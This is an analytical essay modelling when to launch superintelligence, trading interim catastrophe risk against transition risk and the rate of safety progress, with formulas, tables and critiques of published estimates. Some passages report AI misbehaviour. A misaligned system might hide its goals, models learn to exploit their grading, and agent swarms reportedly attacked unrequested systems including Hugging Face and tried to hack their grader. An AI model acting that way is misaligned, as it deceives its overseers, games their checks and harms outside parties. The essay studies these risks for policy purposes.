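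The effect of such events on the transition is much harder to estimate and could be helpful. A war over Taiwan might make governments race, but it could also destroy the factories that produce most advanced AI chips, which would give safety researchers more time. A frightening accident could lead to better rules. If bad and good shocks were equally likely and equally strong, they would add nothing to δ. The proposer's figure depends on governance starting out unusually good, which leaves more room for a shock to make it worse. In a world that is already racing, the same 1% might do much less harm.

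### Would success end the hazard?

Only the part of the yearly risk that superintelligence would remove is a reason not to wait. Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall sharply and stay low. According to the forum *Summary* of his paper, the case for treating risk reduction as overwhelmingly valuable holds only if a period of high risk lasts less than 50 centuries and is followed by a risk below 1% a century. He examines three arguments for such a fall, including the claim that humanity's wisdom will eventually catch up with its power, and finds none convincing.

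The EA Forum commenter titotal supported these doubts by noting that nuclear weapons are still dangerous long after their invention, and saw no reason why later technologies would be different.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that nuclear weapons are better described as a state risk, but thought most AI risk belongs to the transition. He then argued that humanity is very unlikely to have an extremely long future, whatever anyone does now, unless there is some way of organising an advanced society that keeps risk very low. If there is, the outcome depends on whether people reach it before a catastrophe. He thought such an arrangement probably exists, and said this intuition came partly from error-correcting codes, which store information with enough redundancy to repair damage.

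titotal objected to the all-or-nothing reasoning and asked why risk could not simply settle at a low but significant level, such as 1%. Cotton-Barratt accepted that it might. His point was that people who value a vast future should ask whether there is any chance of reaching very low risk, even if it is improbable.

This reply works for a planner who adds up the value of all future years. Suppose an aligned superintelligence has a 10% chance of making humanity secure for a million years and a 90% chance of leaving a hazard of 0.1% a year, under which humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. The secure case then accounts for about 100,000 of the 100,900 expected years, so the planner should choose a date as if success would end the hazard, even though the planner believes it probably won't.

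The reply doesn't help a planner who cares mainly about the next few centuries. Given the same beliefs, that planner should count only a little more than a tenth of the yearly risk as a reason not to wait, so Thorstad's doubts are a reason to wait longer.

Forecasts give the doubters some support. In the institute's rapid case, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, with AI accounting for 10 percentage points. In the slow case, AI accounts for 2 points, or about 30% of the total. Subtracting AI's share leaves about 5% for all other causes in both cases, though subtracting medians is crude. The panel apparently does not expect rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from other dangers. But the experts were forecasting a world with very capable AI, not one with a successfully aligned superintelligence, so their forecasts don't directly test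 Cotton-Barratt's view.

Bostrom's life expectancy figure of 1,400 years would fall to roughly 580 if a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction continued after a successful launch.

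## How large is the transition risk, and how fast does waiting reduce it?

Most estimates of the yearly extinction risk while the world waits are well below 1%. Estimates of the transition risk range from a few per cent to 98%. Timing models need the probability that a launch today would end in catastrophe, but most of the people who gave these figures were answering a different question. The models also need the rate at which that probability falls, which almost nobody has tried to estimate.

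### What the published figures measure

Gan takes the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project, which estimates the chance that AI irreversibly takes over during an 18-month takeoff at full speed. The organisation says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

AI researchers usually give much lower numbers. Gan cites survey medians of 5 to 10% from Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In their 2023 survey, the median was 5% when they asked about AI advances in general and 10% when they asked about people's inability to control AI. The second risk is part of the first, so it can't be larger, and the wording alone seems to have doubled the answer. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a web page that compiles such estimates, lists a newer survey of 1,580 researchers from December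 2024, but that too predates the summer of 2026, when, according to Amodei, AI began to advance drastically faster.

In 2022, Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. The estimate now mainly shows what skilled forecasters believed before current AI systems existed.

In the most recent statement, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He didn't attach a probability to that risk. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

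| Source | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | 18-month takeoff at full speed |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 5–10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date, or 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | 2% or 10% | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100, with slow or rapid progress to 2030 |
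| Christiano, 2026 | "High" | AI takeover | Within three years |

### Why an average would be meaningless

The average of 75%, 25%, 10% and 5% is about 29%, but it isn't an estimate of any one risk because, as Globaia warns, the figures differ in what counts as doom, over what period, and under what conditions.

A takeover need not mean death. The AI Futures Project expects a takeover to happen in steps. At an early step, a company's chief executive might no longer be able to switch off its data centre. At a late one, more than a billion people might be dead. The project leans towards defining takeover by an early step, because governments may be unable to intervene by the late ones. In Bostrom's models, a failed launch kills everyone at once, so the 75% takeover estimate has to be multiplied by the chance that a takeover is fatal before it can be used there. If that chance is a half, the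 input falls to 37.5%.

Some of the estimates also allow for the possibility that superintelligence never arrives. If Samotsvety's forecasters had thought it 80% likely to arrive by 2100 and attributed all the takeover risk to its arrival, their 25% estimate would imply a transition risk of about 31%.

A forecast for the whole century already accounts for the safety work the forecaster expects. Suppose a forecaster expects ten years of research at Binder's rate before launch and puts the risk at launch at 10%. Launching today would then carry a risk of about 27%. With Binder's interim hazard, a planner who enters 27% as the present risk will wait 33 years. One who mistakenly enters 10% will wait only 23, because that calculation counts the same ten years of research twice.

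This is less of a problem for the AI Futures Project's 75% figure, which is for a takeoff at full speed, probably quite soon. The figure still accounts for whatever safety work companies would do during the 18 months.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, which he compares to "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks developers and societies can change the risk through how carefully they train models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. That seems right, but a timing model can account for it only if the planner ties each estimate of p₀ to a particular way of building the system.

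### Where the 75%, the 40% and the 1% come from

All three numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published on 5 August 2026, about a month after its much longer scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the August paper's example, third-party assessors judge each company's safety case, an argument that its systems are safe enough, and the government keeps every company's risk below a threshold. The project supposes this would cut the 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It then assumes three leading companies and arrives at an average of roughly 1% a month for each.

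The last step fits an 18-month takeoff better than a 30-month one. A 40% chance is a cumulative hazard of 0.511, or 0.95% a month for each of three companies over 18 months. If the United States used the extra year that the organisation thinks it could spare, the takeoff would last 30 months and the monthly figure would be 0.57%. At 1% a month each, the three companies' combined risk over 30 months would be 59%.

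The organisation acknowledges that even 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, and a risk of 1% a month is nearly 14,000 times that hourly rate.

The 40% has become harder to rely on since August. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the organisation's own blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects that companies under heavy pressure to continue would probably carry on as before, now with a stamp of approval. Westover also compares waiting for proof of danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. For now, Westover prefers cruder limits, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research.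 If this criticism is correct, trying to run the August regime today might leave the risk well above 40%.

The think tank IFP takes nearly the opposite approach. It wants governments to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and to shift resources towards safety or wider use of AI only if a threshold is crossed. This avoids a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary, but it depends heavily on the measurements that Westover thinks are not yet good enough.

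### How modellers have chosen a rate

Measuring the rate of safety progress directly would require comparing how often launches fail after more and less research, but there may be only one launch. Modellers have therefore set the rate in other ways.

| Model | Progress per year | Time to halve the risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | 10% of remaining risk | 7 years | Illustration |
| McAleese | 1 percentage point | 25 years, from 50% | Guess that alignment takes about 50 years |
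| Bostrom | 0% to 99% of remaining risk | Never, to about 8 weeks | A grid of possibilities |
| Gan | 64% of later hazard | 8 months | Fitted to the 75% and the 40% |

Bostrom's grid is the most transparent of these because readers can look up the answer for whatever rate they believe, but it doesn't help them choose one. Gan's rate is based on two example probabilities, so it can't be better grounded than they are, even though it looks more empirical.

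The percentages also measure different things. Binder's rate applies to the probability of catastrophe and Gan's to the cumulative hazard. The difference hardly matters when the risk is small. Removing 64% of the hazard takes a 10% risk down to 3.7%, a 63% cut. But the same reduction in hazard takes a 75% risk down to 39%, a cut of only 48%. Putting Gan's rate into Binder's formula therefore overstates how fast a very dangerous launch becomes safer.

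*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates safety progress, the ability to develop new capabilities safely, from risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous they are. Most timing models include only safety progress in the rate r and assume that the planner can already evaluate the risk. If a year's delay improved only risk evaluation, r would be zero because the launch would be no safer, but the year could still be valuable if the planner learned not to launch yet.

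### The case for waiting until 2040

The AI Futures Project makes its main argument for a long delay through a story, *AI 2040*. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen instead. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

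Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, gives several reasons for ten years rather than the one or two Amodei asks for. A clever misaligned system might hide its goals until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't count on tests to reveal their mistakes quickly. AI methods may change several times on the way to superintelligence, and each change could force developers to stop and redo training runs. Safe designs may also need more computing power and time. Kokotajlo thinks these delays add up to more than a few months and probably more than a year.

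The plan for using the time starts with systems that would be safe even if the AI were untrustworthy. Independently trained AIs would monitor one another while teams of people tried to defeat the safeguards. Researchers would then use better training data and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to produce honest AIs about as capable as top human experts. The world would pause at that level in the mid-2030s and have huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment, designing systems that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe. If the AIs failed, the pause could continue past 2040.

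Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few. This speedup resembles Bostrom's safety windfall, but it would arrive with expert-level AI rather than with superintelligence. On this view, transition risk might fall slowly for most of the decade and then very fast, unlike Binder's smooth curve. What happens after the mid-2030s would depend on whether those first AI researchers were trustworthy.

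Plan A has three other main parts. All AI research becomes public, which should speed up safety work and expose dangerous practices. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two governments agree to "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the chips added since the deal would be destroyed if it collapsed. This destruction clause addresses a general objection to pauses, which Leicht (2026) describes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* as the danger of halting progress and then resuming it in a worse position. Without the clause, the stockpile of unused chips could make a later takeoff much faster.

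### What the delays imply about yearly progress

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. This estimate and the August example give a rough picture of what the organisation's members expect delay to achieve.

| Path | Extra time | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% |
| Safety cases, staying ahead of China | Up to about 1 year | 40% |
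| Plan A | About 10 years | About 15% |

If time were the only difference, the first year would remove 47% of the risk, and each of the next nine would remove about 10% of what remained. The average over the decade would be about 15% a year, not far from the rate in Binder's illustration.

Under Plan A, two rival governments also cooperate, companies publish their research, and no project can race in secret for long. These conditions would make a launch safer even if they took no time. If they accounted for half of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale), waiting would reduce the risk by about 8% a year instead of 15%. The figures also come from different people describing slightly different disasters.

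A later document from the same group suggests that waiting reduces the risk more slowly at first. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover", which, read literally, means the risk would still be above 50% after a year's delay. Starting from 75%, the first year would therefore remove at most a third of the risk, compared with 47% in the August example. Gan's method would then give a monthly rate of at most 5.8% instead of 8.3%. That upper limit is about 0.70 of the fitted productivity, just above the 0.69 that the strictest learn-first policy needs for both of its guarantees to hold.

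The difference could come from the policies, since a compute cap does less than a working system of safety cases would. Or nobody may have intended readers to rely so heavily on the August figures.

Plan A's 15% is not an overall forecast either, because it assumes that the plan, or something like it, happens. Plan A puts the chance of that at 5 to 20%. Someone who put it at 20%, and the risk otherwise at 75%, would estimate the overall risk at 63%.

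### What the critics of Plan A want instead

Some of the sharpest criticism in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement came from people who want an even slower path. One commenter argued that limits on data centres won't be enough, because researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. They would restrict publication and let only people with security clearances work on advanced methods, which is almost the opposite of Plan A's openness. They put the probability of extinction or the loss of any real human control at 98% if the major labs continue roughly as they have.

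One author replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn the efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. A third doubted that small laboratories are much of a threat, arguing that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power.

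In a timing model, this dispute is about whether r is positive or negative. Openness lets more people work on safety, which should raise r. But it also spreads whatever would let someone launch early and carelessly, so the danger could grow during the wait if the commenter is right about cheap algorithms. The commenter still wants as much delay as possible, hoping that something unforeseen will rescue the situation, which in Binder's framework is a bet on a sudden jump in safety.

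A contributor to the scenario suggested tightening the supply of computing power and letting algorithms improve slowly, instead of building many data centres and suppressing better algorithms. The contributor thought this alone might provide 15 to 30 more years. Others wanted to halt for longer and use the time to enhance human intelligence. One of them wrote that humanity could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

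One response to the proposal to enhance human intelligence was that enhanced people might race to build superintelligence even faster, and that raising everyone's intelligence substantially would take at least 30 years and is unlikely even in 60. At Binder's interim hazard, a 30-year wait adds about three percentage points of extinction risk, which is small compared with the launch risk if that is really near 98%. But more than a fifth of the people alive today would die of ordinary causes in that time, so a planner in Bostrom's models would need to expect a far larger benefit to justify the wait.

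### Is safety research keeping up?

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei writes that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, so researchers can study those faults directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

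Amodei's argument is a good reason to think that a year of research achieves more now than it did three years ago. Experiments with automated researchers support this conclusion, at least for faults that people can already describe and measure. As Gan notes, though, the argument does not include a number.

Amodei's case for slowing down rests mainly on two pieces of evidence that safety work is falling behind. First, AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, and Amodei fears that AI development could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar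 faults could take over much of the internet. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had milder incidents of the same kind.

The two lines of evidence are compatible, because growing capability can cancel even rapid safety progress. Binder's r describes progress on a fixed target, so during an unrestrained race it is weak evidence of whether the next system will be safer than the current one. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence about the present risk than about r, because it exposed a failure without showing how quickly researchers can fix it.

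Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for the AI Futures Project that Amodei's year or two is far too short. He reads Amodei's second essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk "very small", and argues that reducing the risk that far would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

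Part of the disagreement comes from treating "greatly reduce" and "very small" as the same claim. In the AI Futures Project's own example, a delay of at most a year or so cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, which is a large reduction but still leaves a terrible risk. The next table gives the years of safety work needed to reduce the risk to 1%, ignoring any danger during the wait.

| Starting risk | At Gan's fitted rate | At 15% a year | At Binder's rate |
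|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.8 | 27 | 43 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 20 | 32 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 14 | 23 |

Amodei's one or two years is nearly enough only in the bottom left corner of the table, which combines the researchers' survey answers with Gan's very fast rate. Lifland's "many years" is right in almost every other cell. Neither has evidence to settle which column to use, and that choice matters more here than the choice of row.

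The measures under discussion in late 2026 would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Amodei favours a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before companies may use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland's modelling suggests that such a rule, in force from January 2027, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. That much extra research would remove 26 to 35% of the later hazard at Gan's fitted rate, and 3 to 4% of the risk at Binder's rate. Amodei has committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version, which would delay the same milestone by about four weeks if it lasted throughout the takeoff. In Lifland's model, starting a large training run six weeks later while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that this is a slight underestimate.

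## Which assumptions change the recommended delay most?

Published estimates of the yearly extinction risk while waiting differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, estimates of transition risk range from a few per cent to 98%, and the rate of safety progress is mostly guesswork. How much these disagreements matter depends on how strongly each input affects the best launch date. This is easiest to check in the simplest model, which has only three inputs.

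Suppose that the interim hazard δ is 0.5% a year, the present transition risk p₀ is 20%, and safety work reduces that risk at a rate r of 10% a year. The break-even rule then gives

p* = 0.005/(0.005 + 0.1) ≈ 4.8%, and t* = (1/0.1) × ln(0.20/0.0476) ≈ 14.4 years.

The base case assumes a yearly risk more than five times the 0.09% that Ord's estimates imply for risks other than AI, so it fairly strongly favors hurrying. At 0.09%, the recommended delay would be 31 years.

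### One input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and holds the other two fixed. The last column shows how many percentage points of success a planner loses by waiting 14.4 years anyway.

| Change | Break-even risk | Optimal delay | Chance of success | Loss from waiting 14.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4.8% | 14.4 years | 88.6% | – |
| δ doubled to 1% | 9.1% | 7.9 years | 84.0% | 1.5 |
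| δ halved to 0.25% | 2.4% | 21.0 years | 92.6% | 0.7 |
| p₀ halved to 10% | 4.8% | 7.4 years | 91.8% | 0.9 |
| p₀ doubled to 40% | 4.8% | 21.3 years | 85.6% | 1.4 |
| r raised to 20% | 2.4% | 10.5 years | 92.6% | 0.5 |
| r cut to 5% | 9.1% | 15.8 years | 84.0% | under 0.1 |
| r cut to 1% | 33.3% | None | 80.0% | 3.1 |

Doubling p₀ adds exactly (ln 2)/r to the delay, or 6.9 years, because safety work takes that long to halve the risk. Doubling δ nearly doubles the break-even risk, which shortens the delay by almost as much. Both shifts depend on r. Doubling p₀ would add 14 years if r were 5%, but only 3.5 years if r were 20%.

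Changing r itself has no single direction. Waiting helps at all only if the first year's gain in safety exceeds the interim hazard, which requires

r > δ × (1 − p₀)/p₀ = 0.005 × 0.8/0.2 = 2%.

Just above that threshold, the delay is very sensitive to r, rising from zero at 2% to 7 years at 2.5%. It peaks at about 16 years when r is near 6%, then falls because faster research needs less time. Any rate from 4% to 10% gives a delay of 14 to 16 years, so disagreements about r within that range change the recommended date by about two years at most.

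Real disagreements about the inputs are much wider than a factor of two. Setting the interim hazard to the superforecasters' extinction rate for nuclear war and pandemics alone, about 0.001% a year, would lengthen the base-case delay from 14.4 years to 76. A present risk of 5% would shorten the delay to six months, and one of 75% would lengthen it to 28 years. Progress at the rate fitted in Gan's model would shorten it to 3.6 years. Measured in years, the interim hazard seems to matter most. But in each of these four cases, a planner who stuck to 14.4 years would lower the chance of success by 3 to 7 percentage points, so no input clearly dominates by that measure.

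The best date can also change a lot with little effect on safety. In one of Gan's variants, half of what researchers learn early becomes useless by the end of the takeoff. The best time to begin a year's pause is then month 2 of an 18-month takeoff, or month 21 of a 36-month one. Waiting until then instead of pausing immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 0.03 percentage points in the 18-month takeoff and 1.1 in the 36-month one.

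Comparisons between policies may depend less on a model's assumptions than dates or risk levels do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* changes its assumptions one at a time, including the judgement about how much a pause would achieve. Changing that judgement moves the fitted productivity of safety research between 0.060 and 0.117 a month, and the chance of catastrophe under one set of rules between 43% and 58%. In every variation, however, taking compute for safety from capability research removes 22 to 28% more hazard than taking the same amount from customers.

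### What the hazard counts

The planner's goal can change the effective hazard, δ, more than any dispute about the facts. If the planner counts only extinction, δ might be 0.1% a year, which gives a break-even risk of about 1% when r is 10%. Counting the deaths of people now alive raises δ to Bostrom's mortality figure of 2.5% a year and the break-even risk to 20%.

The next table shows how the recommended delay changes when misuse of AI adds a 0.5% yearly chance that everyone dies. It starts from a transition risk of 50%, because at 20% the planner who counts deaths at 2.5% a year would launch at once with or without this added risk. For simplicity, the last three rows treat life after a successful launch as so good that years lived before it hardly matter.

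| What counts as a loss | Yearly hazard | Delay | Delay with the added misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.1% | 39 years | 22 years |
| Deaths at the world's actual rate | 0.8% | 19 years | 15 years |
| Deaths at 2.5% a year | 2.5% | 9.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same deaths, with 3% impatience | 5.5% | 3.4 years | 2.9 years |

The same half-point increase multiplies the first planner's hazard by six but the third planner's by only 1.2, so news about misuse should matter far more to someone worried about extinction than to someone worried mainly about ordinary deaths. The difference would be smaller for a misuse event that left survivors.

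The last row adds a 3% discount rate. When life after the launch is much better than life before it, discounting has the same effect as extra mortality, and the break-even risk approaches (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), where m₀ is the death rate and ρ is the discount rate. Bostrom notes that it could be best to launch eventually even if people stopped dying. For example, if nobody dies before or after a successful launch and the launch doubles the quality of life, a planner with a 3% discount rate waits about 15 years, until the risk that the launch kills everyone has fallen from 50% to 11.5%.

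That result comes entirely from the discount rate. Without discounting, the planner would keep waiting for a safer launch, because there are no deaths to prevent. Many people will find the result absurd, since the people in this scenario could live forever without taking the gamble.

### A hazard that rises during the wait

All these figures use a constant interim hazard, but the hazard may rise as AI spreads. Let it start at δ₀ and grow at a rate g. As long as the risk at launch is fairly small, the best delay is roughly

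t* ≈ ln(p₀r/δ₀)/(r + g).

Growth in the hazard therefore affects the denominator much as faster safety progress does. In the base case, a hazard that grows by 5% a year shortens the wait from 14.4 years to 9.8. If it doubles every five years, the wait is 6.3 years. Measures that reduce the hazard make g negative and lengthen the wait.

The effect of a pause also depends on why the hazard is rising. If more capable AI makes the world more dangerous, as in the models of Gan and of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, pausing capability also stops that part of the rise, and a planner who puts the whole increase into g would exaggerate the danger of pausing. But the hazard can keep growing during a pause if existing models become cheaper and reach more people every year.

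In Gan's scenario, the monthly hazard at full speed rises about 250-fold over the takeoff, and most of the benefit of early research comes from reducing that later danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers the opposite extreme, in which the AI in use is equally dangerous at every level of capability, advances carry no risk of their own, and safety knowledge builds up at a constant rate. Slowing down then always increases the danger because it prolongs exposure to the takeoff, and more safety knowledge only makes the extra time less dangerous.

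A temporary peak in the hazard is a weaker reason to launch now than a lasting danger, but it can mislead a planner who looks only one year ahead. Suppose the interim hazard is 3% a year for five years, until defences improve, and 0.1% a year afterwards. With p₀ at 20% and r at 10%, launching now succeeds 80% of the time. The first year of waiting improves the chance of a successful transition by 2.5% in relative terms, which is less than the hazard, so launching now looks right. But a plan to wait 30 years succeeds 83% of the time, even after counting the risk of catastrophe during the wait.

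### Danger that outlasts the launch

If some yearly hazard η remains after success, a planner who wants humanity to survive to some distant date counts only the part that success would remove:

p* = (δ − η)/(δ − η + r).

In the base case, if 0.3 percentage points of the 0.5% yearly hazard would remain after the transition, the break-even risk falls to about 2% and the delay rises to 23 years. A planner who wants to maximize humanity's average survival time gets almost the same answer by replacing death rates with extinction rates in Bostrom's formula.

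So far, η is the same whatever the launch date. The superintelligence itself might also remain dangerous after the launch, as in one of Gan's variants, and safety work done beforehand could reduce that danger.

Adding a later danger to the base case raises the best wait from 14.4 years to about 21, if that danger has a cumulative hazard of 0.2 for a launch now and shrinks by 10% with each year of delay, as the launch risk does. Doubling p₀ has nearly the same effect, because in both cases safety work has roughly twice as much danger to remove.

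Danger that continues after launch favours waiting. It could come from things like war and pandemics, if superintelligence doesn't protect the world from them, or from the system itself, if it seems safe at launch but doesn't stay safe. These two possibilities call for different evidence.

### Shocks that cut the wait short

If a war or a political crisis makes the eventual launch more dangerous, its effect on the best date depends on what happens next.

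Suppose a shock with a 1% yearly chance multiplies the remaining transition risk by 1.5 but leaves the planner in control. The planner can then wait another four years, which brings the risk back down but adds about 2% to the interim hazard. The possibility of one such shock brings the planned launch forward by only about four months.

Now suppose that the shock instead ends the careful period, and someone launches immediately with a transition risk q. If s is the yearly chance of this happening, the break-even risk becomes

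p* = (δ + sq)/(δ + s + r).

Setting s to 1% and q to 30% raises p* from 4.8% to 7.0% and shortens the wait from 14.4 years to 10.6. If the direct extinction hazard were 0.1%, the same values would shorten the wait from 30 years to 17. When a planner estimates that direct extinction risk is low, losing control of the launch can therefore be the main danger of waiting.

This danger also grows as safety work lowers the launch risk. At the start, the shock raises that risk from 20% to 30%. Once safety work has brought it down to 7%, the same shock adds 23 points, because a careless launch would use none of that work. If researchers could put some of their progress into a form that even a careless developer would use, q would fall over time and the planner could wait longer.

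### A floor under the transition risk

Exponential decline implies that enough research can make a launch almost perfectly safe. Some of the risk may be impossible to remove, for example because nobody can test a superintelligence in every situation it will meet. If the transition risk can never fall below p_min, and safety work reduces only the part above it, the break-even risk is

p* = (δ + r × p_min)/(δ + r).

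If launch risk has a floor that no amount of work can get below, the recommended wait is shorter, because less of the risk can be removed and the useful work is finished sooner. In the base case, a 3% floor shortens the wait from 14.4 years to 13 and raises the acceptable launch risk from 4.8% to 7.6%. A 10% floor shortens the wait to 8.5 years and raises the acceptable risk to 14.3%.

Assuming that alignment work can't remove some of the transition risk makes the recommended launch earlier and more dangerous, but in Growiec and Prettner's model the same assumption may be a reason never to launch. A planner who makes this assumption has to decide what a world without superintelligence is worth before the formula can give a sensible date.

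### Why an average rate of progress misleads

Most planners will be unsure of all three inputs, and one shortcut is to use the average of each. Using the average p₀ gives exactly the right date if the planner must commit to a date in advance and the other inputs don't vary with p₀, because the chance of success falls linearly as p₀ rises. The average δ works well enough for short waits. If the interim hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, the best date is less than six months later than with a known hazard of 0.5%.

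Planning with the average value of r, the rate at which transition risk falls, can go badly wrong. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. At the average of 10%, the recommended delay is 14.4 years, which leaves a transition risk of 4.8%. But the risk after 14.4 years is 17.3% if r is 1% and 1.3% if r is 19%, for an average of 9.3%. The chance of success is therefore 84.4%, not the 88.6% the planner expects. Committing in advance to a delay of about 8.9 years gives the best chance, 85.1%.

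Using the average rate of progress understates the risk because fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove, so it can't make up for slow progress. By the ninth year, more than four-fifths of the expected risk comes from the slow case, where another year of work achieves very little. When even the slower rate is useful, using the average can instead make the recommended wait too short. If the rate, r, is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, the average gives a wait of 7.6 years, but the best wait is 8.3.

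Uncertainty about r matters even more when it is correlated with uncertainty about p₀. If alignment is hard, a launch today is probably very dangerous and research is probably slow. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to an easy world, with a 5% risk and 19% annual progress, and a hard one, with a 35% risk and 1% annual progress. The averages are still 20% and 10%, but the best wait is only 3.6 years. Waiting 14.4 years gives a 78.8% chance of success, compared with 80% for launching immediately.

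Gan's results depend on a similar choice about which inputs should vary together. If research is half as productive as expected but the AI systems are just as dangerous before any safety work, the risk of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75% to 93.5%, and a ceiling on the monthly hazard lowers it by 5.4 percentage points. If the systems' dangers are instead scaled down to keep the full-speed risk at 75%, the same ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 points. Anyone who revises r should therefore check whether the reason for the revision also changes p₀, which a table that changes one input at a time can't show.

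### What it is worth to learn the rate

A planner who learned r would not have to compromise between the slow and fast cases. In the example with rates of 1% and 19%, the planner should launch now if progress is slow and wait 10.8 years if it is fast. Learning which case holds at the outset raises the average chance of success from 85.1% to 86.2%. Learning it after three years still provides about 0.7 points of that gain. The benefit is substantial, since one percentage point equals about two years of interim hazard.

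The information is valuable only if it would change what the planner does. In the example with an easy world and a hard one, the best waits are 3.5 and 4.9 years, which are close enough that finding out which world is real would add almost nothing to the average chance of success. It would still change the planner's expectations a lot, because the chance of success is 96% in the easy world and 65% in the hard one.

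A regulator who has promised to keep risk below a fixed limit has to wait longer when r is lower, whereas the planner in the simplest model gives up on waiting when r is very low. Safety work takes 30 years to bring a 20% transition risk down to 1% if r is 10%, 60 years if r is 5% and 300 years if r is 1%. In Gan's simulations, a ceiling designed to cause 12 months of delay causes 25 months if research is half as productive as expected, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that fix how a lab divides its compute keep the same dates however productive research is, but leave the risk uncertain.

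Learning r may require time and more capable AI. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, what people learn from using a technology at larger scale can change the meaning of earlier evidence. By the same reasoning, a year of good results on today's models could be weak evidence about r for a superintelligence. If researchers can learn r only by building more dangerous systems, the planner has to subtract the added danger from the value of the information.

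Some experiments avoid much of this problem. Researchers could give similar models different amounts of safety work, then measure how often each one fails at tasks where failure does little harm. They could repeat the comparison on stronger models to see how much of the benefit carries over. These experiments would not measure the chance of catastrophe directly, but even a rough result could help. In the base case, evidence that r is above 4% instead of below 2% would change the recommendation from launching now to waiting more than a decade, unless r is much higher than 10%.

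## What happens when rivals choose their own dates?

The delays calculated so far all assume that one planner controls the launch. In practice, several companies and at least two governments might be able to build superintelligence, and whichever tolerates the most risk will tend to set the date for everyone.

### A government that counts its own survival

Binder pointed out in 2021 that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals, than about humanity's. A war can destroy a government without causing human extinction, so a government faces a higher yearly hazard than humanity does. Under the break-even rule, the transition risk acceptable to the government is therefore also higher.

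In the worked example of Binder's model, with a 20% transition risk today, safety progress of 10% a year and an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity does best to wait 30 years, for a 96% chance of success. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction calculates

p* = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 9.1%,

and launches after 7.9 years. Humanity's chance of success falls to 90%. The government has followed its own interests correctly, but everyone else bears nearly six extra percentage points of risk.

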